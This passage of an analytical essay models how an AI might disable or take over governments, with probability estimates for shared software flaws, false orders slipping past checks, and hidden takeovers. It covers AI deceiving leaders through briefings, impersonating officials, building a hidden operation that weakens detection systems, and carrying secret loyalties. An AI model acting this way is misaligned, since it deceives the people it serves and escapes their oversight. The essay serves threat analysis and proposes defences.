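but the chance of winning over a majority would be practically zero. One traitor can open a door, as Amin's enemies found in Kabul. To govern, an attacker needs most of the soldiers, police and clerks to do their jobs, and the Soviet Union could not arrange that for Karmal.

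### 193 governments

Warden's plans concerned one country at a time. An AI that wanted to stop all human governments from resisting it would face the 193 member states of the United Nations at once. Suppose it had a 95% chance of disabling each, independently of the rest (a made-up figure, and a very generous one, given that the table above gave it 16% against one state). On average, about ten governments would survive, since 193 × 0.05 ≈ 9.7. The chance of disabling all of them would be

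0.95¹⁹³ ≈ 0.00005,

or about 1 in 20,000. For an even chance of disabling them all, it would have to succeed against each with probability 99.64%.

Disabled governments would also recover. If each had a 1% chance of recovering on any given day, about two would come back daily at first, and the AI would have to disable them again while dealing with the survivors.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, makes a similar argument about the human species in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought people were "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". They concluded that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction.

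The large number of governments gives less protection than odds of 1 in 20,000 imply, because governments are very unequal in power. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and an AI with the same 95% chance against each would disable all nine with probability 0.95⁹ ≈ 63%. The ten or so governments that survived might be small island states that could keep order at home but could do nothing about an attacker elsewhere. They would still matter if the AI needed every government to fall, but an attacker with a less ambitious aim could ignore them.

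### Shared systems

The calculation also assumes that each government would survive or fall independently of the others, which is doubtful when many of them use the same software, cloud services and AI models. A flaw in a shared product can disable many unconnected organisations at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and emergency call centres. Most of the machines were working again within about ten days, and no government fell.

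Suppose there is a 10% chance that all 193 governments share a flaw that lets the AI disable every one of them. If there is no such flaw, it disables each with probability 0.944. Each government's overall risk is then the same as before:

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.944 ≈ 0.95.

The average number of survivors is also unchanged, at about ten. But the chance that none survives has risen from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 10, because it now depends only on the shared flaw. Even a 1% chance of such a flaw would make this outcome about 200 times as likely as it would be if failures were independent.

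Governments do not all use the same systems. China and Russia use less American software than Europe does, and many poorer states do much of their work on paper. Some old systems are safe from remote attack because they were never connected to a network. But systems are becoming more connected, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that putting AI into critical national infrastructure "almost certainly" gives attackers more to exploit.

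If most governments came to rely on the same two or three AI models for their daily work, an AI might need only two or three attacks to reach nearly all of them, rather than a separate attack on each. The people inside those governments could still find other ways to work.

### Taking over the nodes

An AI might do better to control what passes through a government's nodes (the people, sites and links that carry its decisions) and leave them working. The discussion so far has assumed that it tries to destroy or disconnect them. Controlling what passes through them is a more serious threat than decapitation, because it would let the attacker use the defender's structure.

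The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, criticised RAND's study on related grounds in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It pointed out that conquerors seldom kill everyone. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, or about 0.01%, and led the country to surrender.

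The group is right that taking control requires far less killing than extinction does, so RAND's conclusion offers little reassurance about control. But Rotterdam is a poor example of what an AI could do from a distance, because German troops were already in the city and the Dutch army was losing. Four days earlier, a German airborne force had tried to seize the government in The Hague and failed. The queen and her ministers then escaped to London, but they left behind a general with the authority to surrender, and most of the army obeyed him. Germany won a quick surrender because the Dutch chain of command still worked.

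Later events support the Observatory better. Most Dutch civil servants stayed at their desks under a German commissioner, and their efficient records helped the occupiers find and deport the country's Jews. An occupier who had destroyed the ministries would have had to build the administration and its records himself.

An AI could in principle take over a government's nodes by deceiving or impersonating the people who run them, or by doing their jobs. Deception can cripple a government even when all its communications work, as false reports helped to cripple Saddam Hussein's in 2003. His officials lied to him out of fear, but an AI that wrote a leader's briefings could mislead that leader just as thoroughly without frightening anyone.

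The last of these methods needs no break-in if governments have already given the jobs to AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse. They worry about systems built to be loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group having sole access to the most capable models. In their main scenario, people use AI to seize power for themselves. A commenter on the post adds that such people would make it easy for the AI to take power instead, because they would have to trust it and would have few humans left to control it.

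Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, gives her own view of how this might happen in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She fears that agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, weaken the systems meant to detect it and draw newer models into it. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, the hidden group could come to control the development of later systems. By then governments and armed forces might depend on those systems completely. Cotra thinks the incident took AI "more than 50% of the way" to a takeover, compared with earlier cases of cheating. She thinks AI agents will probably be able to start such an operation by early 2027, but she does not predict a takeover by then.

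Her percentage is a judgement about how alarming the incident was, and nobody can measure such a distance. Her scenario is also a chain, and it fails if the company finds the hidden group or if governments keep other ways of working. But time would be on the attacker's side. Human attackers had to exploit the confusion before a substitute took over, which required *R* > *A*. Nobody looks for a substitute until they know that they need one. If it takes *D* hours to discover the takeover, the condition becomes

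*D* + *R* > *A*.

An air strike is noticed immediately, so *D* is close to zero. A hidden takeover might go unnoticed for months, and by then a well-prepared successor might be relying on the same compromised systems as his predecessor.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They hold that losing control is the default result of building superhuman AI, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports. They offer the book's story of how a disaster might unfold only as an example, according to *Book Review* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Yudkowsky has long compared the problem to playing chess against a much stronger opponent, where you can predict that you will lose even though you cannot predict the opponent's moves.

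This is a good answer to anyone who rejects the danger because no one can describe the AI's exact plan. It also means that the made-up chances in the table may be far too low, since people chose them by imagining human methods. But both sides in chess start with equal pieces, and a much weaker player can win if the stronger one starts with too few. An AI that controls nothing outside its own computers is like a player with few pieces. How many it gets depends largely on what people connect it to and which decisions they let it make.

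### Force, maintenance and people who refuse

The best reply to this case is that an AI would still need physical force. A false order does nothing until somebody carries it out, and soldiers told to arrest their own ministers may ask questions. Czechoslovakia's president refused to appoint Indra's government in 1968, even with Soviet troops in the streets. An AI would have the same difficulty in a country where people still held the weapons and the keys. It could try speaking in the name of a leader whom soldiers already obeyed, but this would work only until somebody checked.

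Suppose each false order has a 1% chance of prompting a check that exposes the deception. The AI then has a 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13% chance of issuing 200 false orders without discovery. If officials use the same AI to check orders, and the chance of exposure falls to 0.1% per order, that probability rises to 82%. The protection human institutions provide therefore depends on how much checking people still do themselves.

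An AI would also have to keep itself running. Vermeer lists four things it would need to wipe out humanity: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without people to support it. He thinks the attempt would fail if any one were missing, but that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

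The last requirement is a strong argument against paralysing a whole society. Data centres need electricity, cooling, spare parts and people to fit them. An AI that brought down the power grid and scattered the engineers would cut off its own supplies, unless it already had robots and factories to replace them. Until it had those, it would have good reason to keep society working, so defenders should worry more about an AI taking control of working institutions than about it destroying them. This dependence also gives people some power over the AI, since they can withhold what it needs if they find out in time and can agree to act.

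### What defenders can do

Most defences against human attackers would also help against an AI, but officials must also be able to work when their computers are running normally but can't be trusted.

In June 2017, malicious software that Russia had released in Ukraine spread to companies around the world, and the shipping company Maersk had to work without its computers. The software wiped every copy of the directory that controlled access to Maersk's network, except one in Ghana that was offline because of a power cut. Staff used that copy to rebuild the network in about ten days. In the meantime they took bookings by hand, and the chairman later said volumes had fallen by only 20%. A government could keep such a copy offline on purpose, along with paper records and radios. It would also have to practise using them, because staff who have relied on software for years may no longer know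 how to do the work without it.

Continuity planners name successors for officials. For each important job they give to an AI, they could also name a person who can take it over and has the authority to switch the system off. That person needs regular practice at the job. Officials can also confirm unusual orders in person or through a separate channel, which takes longer but makes impersonation harder.

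Using varied systems reduces the risk of everything failing together but makes small failures more frequent. Suppose each AI supplier has a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw. A government that uses one supplier for everything has a 10% chance of losing everything. If it divides the work among three, and their flaws are independent, the chance of losing everything falls to 0.1³ = 0.1%, but the chance of losing something rises to 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%. However, the three suppliers may be less independent than they look if they rent the same data centres or train their models on much the same material.

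Davidson and his co-authors want rules that stop AI systems from helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and shared access for several parties to the most capable systems. Unlike backup command posts, these measures would make a takeover harder to prepare. But they rely on auditors recognising hidden loyalties, which a highly capable system might conceal.

Local authority is the hardest defence to get right. Mayors and regional officials can keep water, clinics and food distribution going if they have the legal power, the money and some practice. But if they are allowed to act alone when they lose contact with the capital, an attacker could exploit this by faking a loss of contact or impersonating the national government. Governments could reduce this danger by requiring several independent signs that contact is lost. They could also limit local officials to actions that can be reversed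 later, such as opening food stores early, so that a false alarm could not lead them to start a war.
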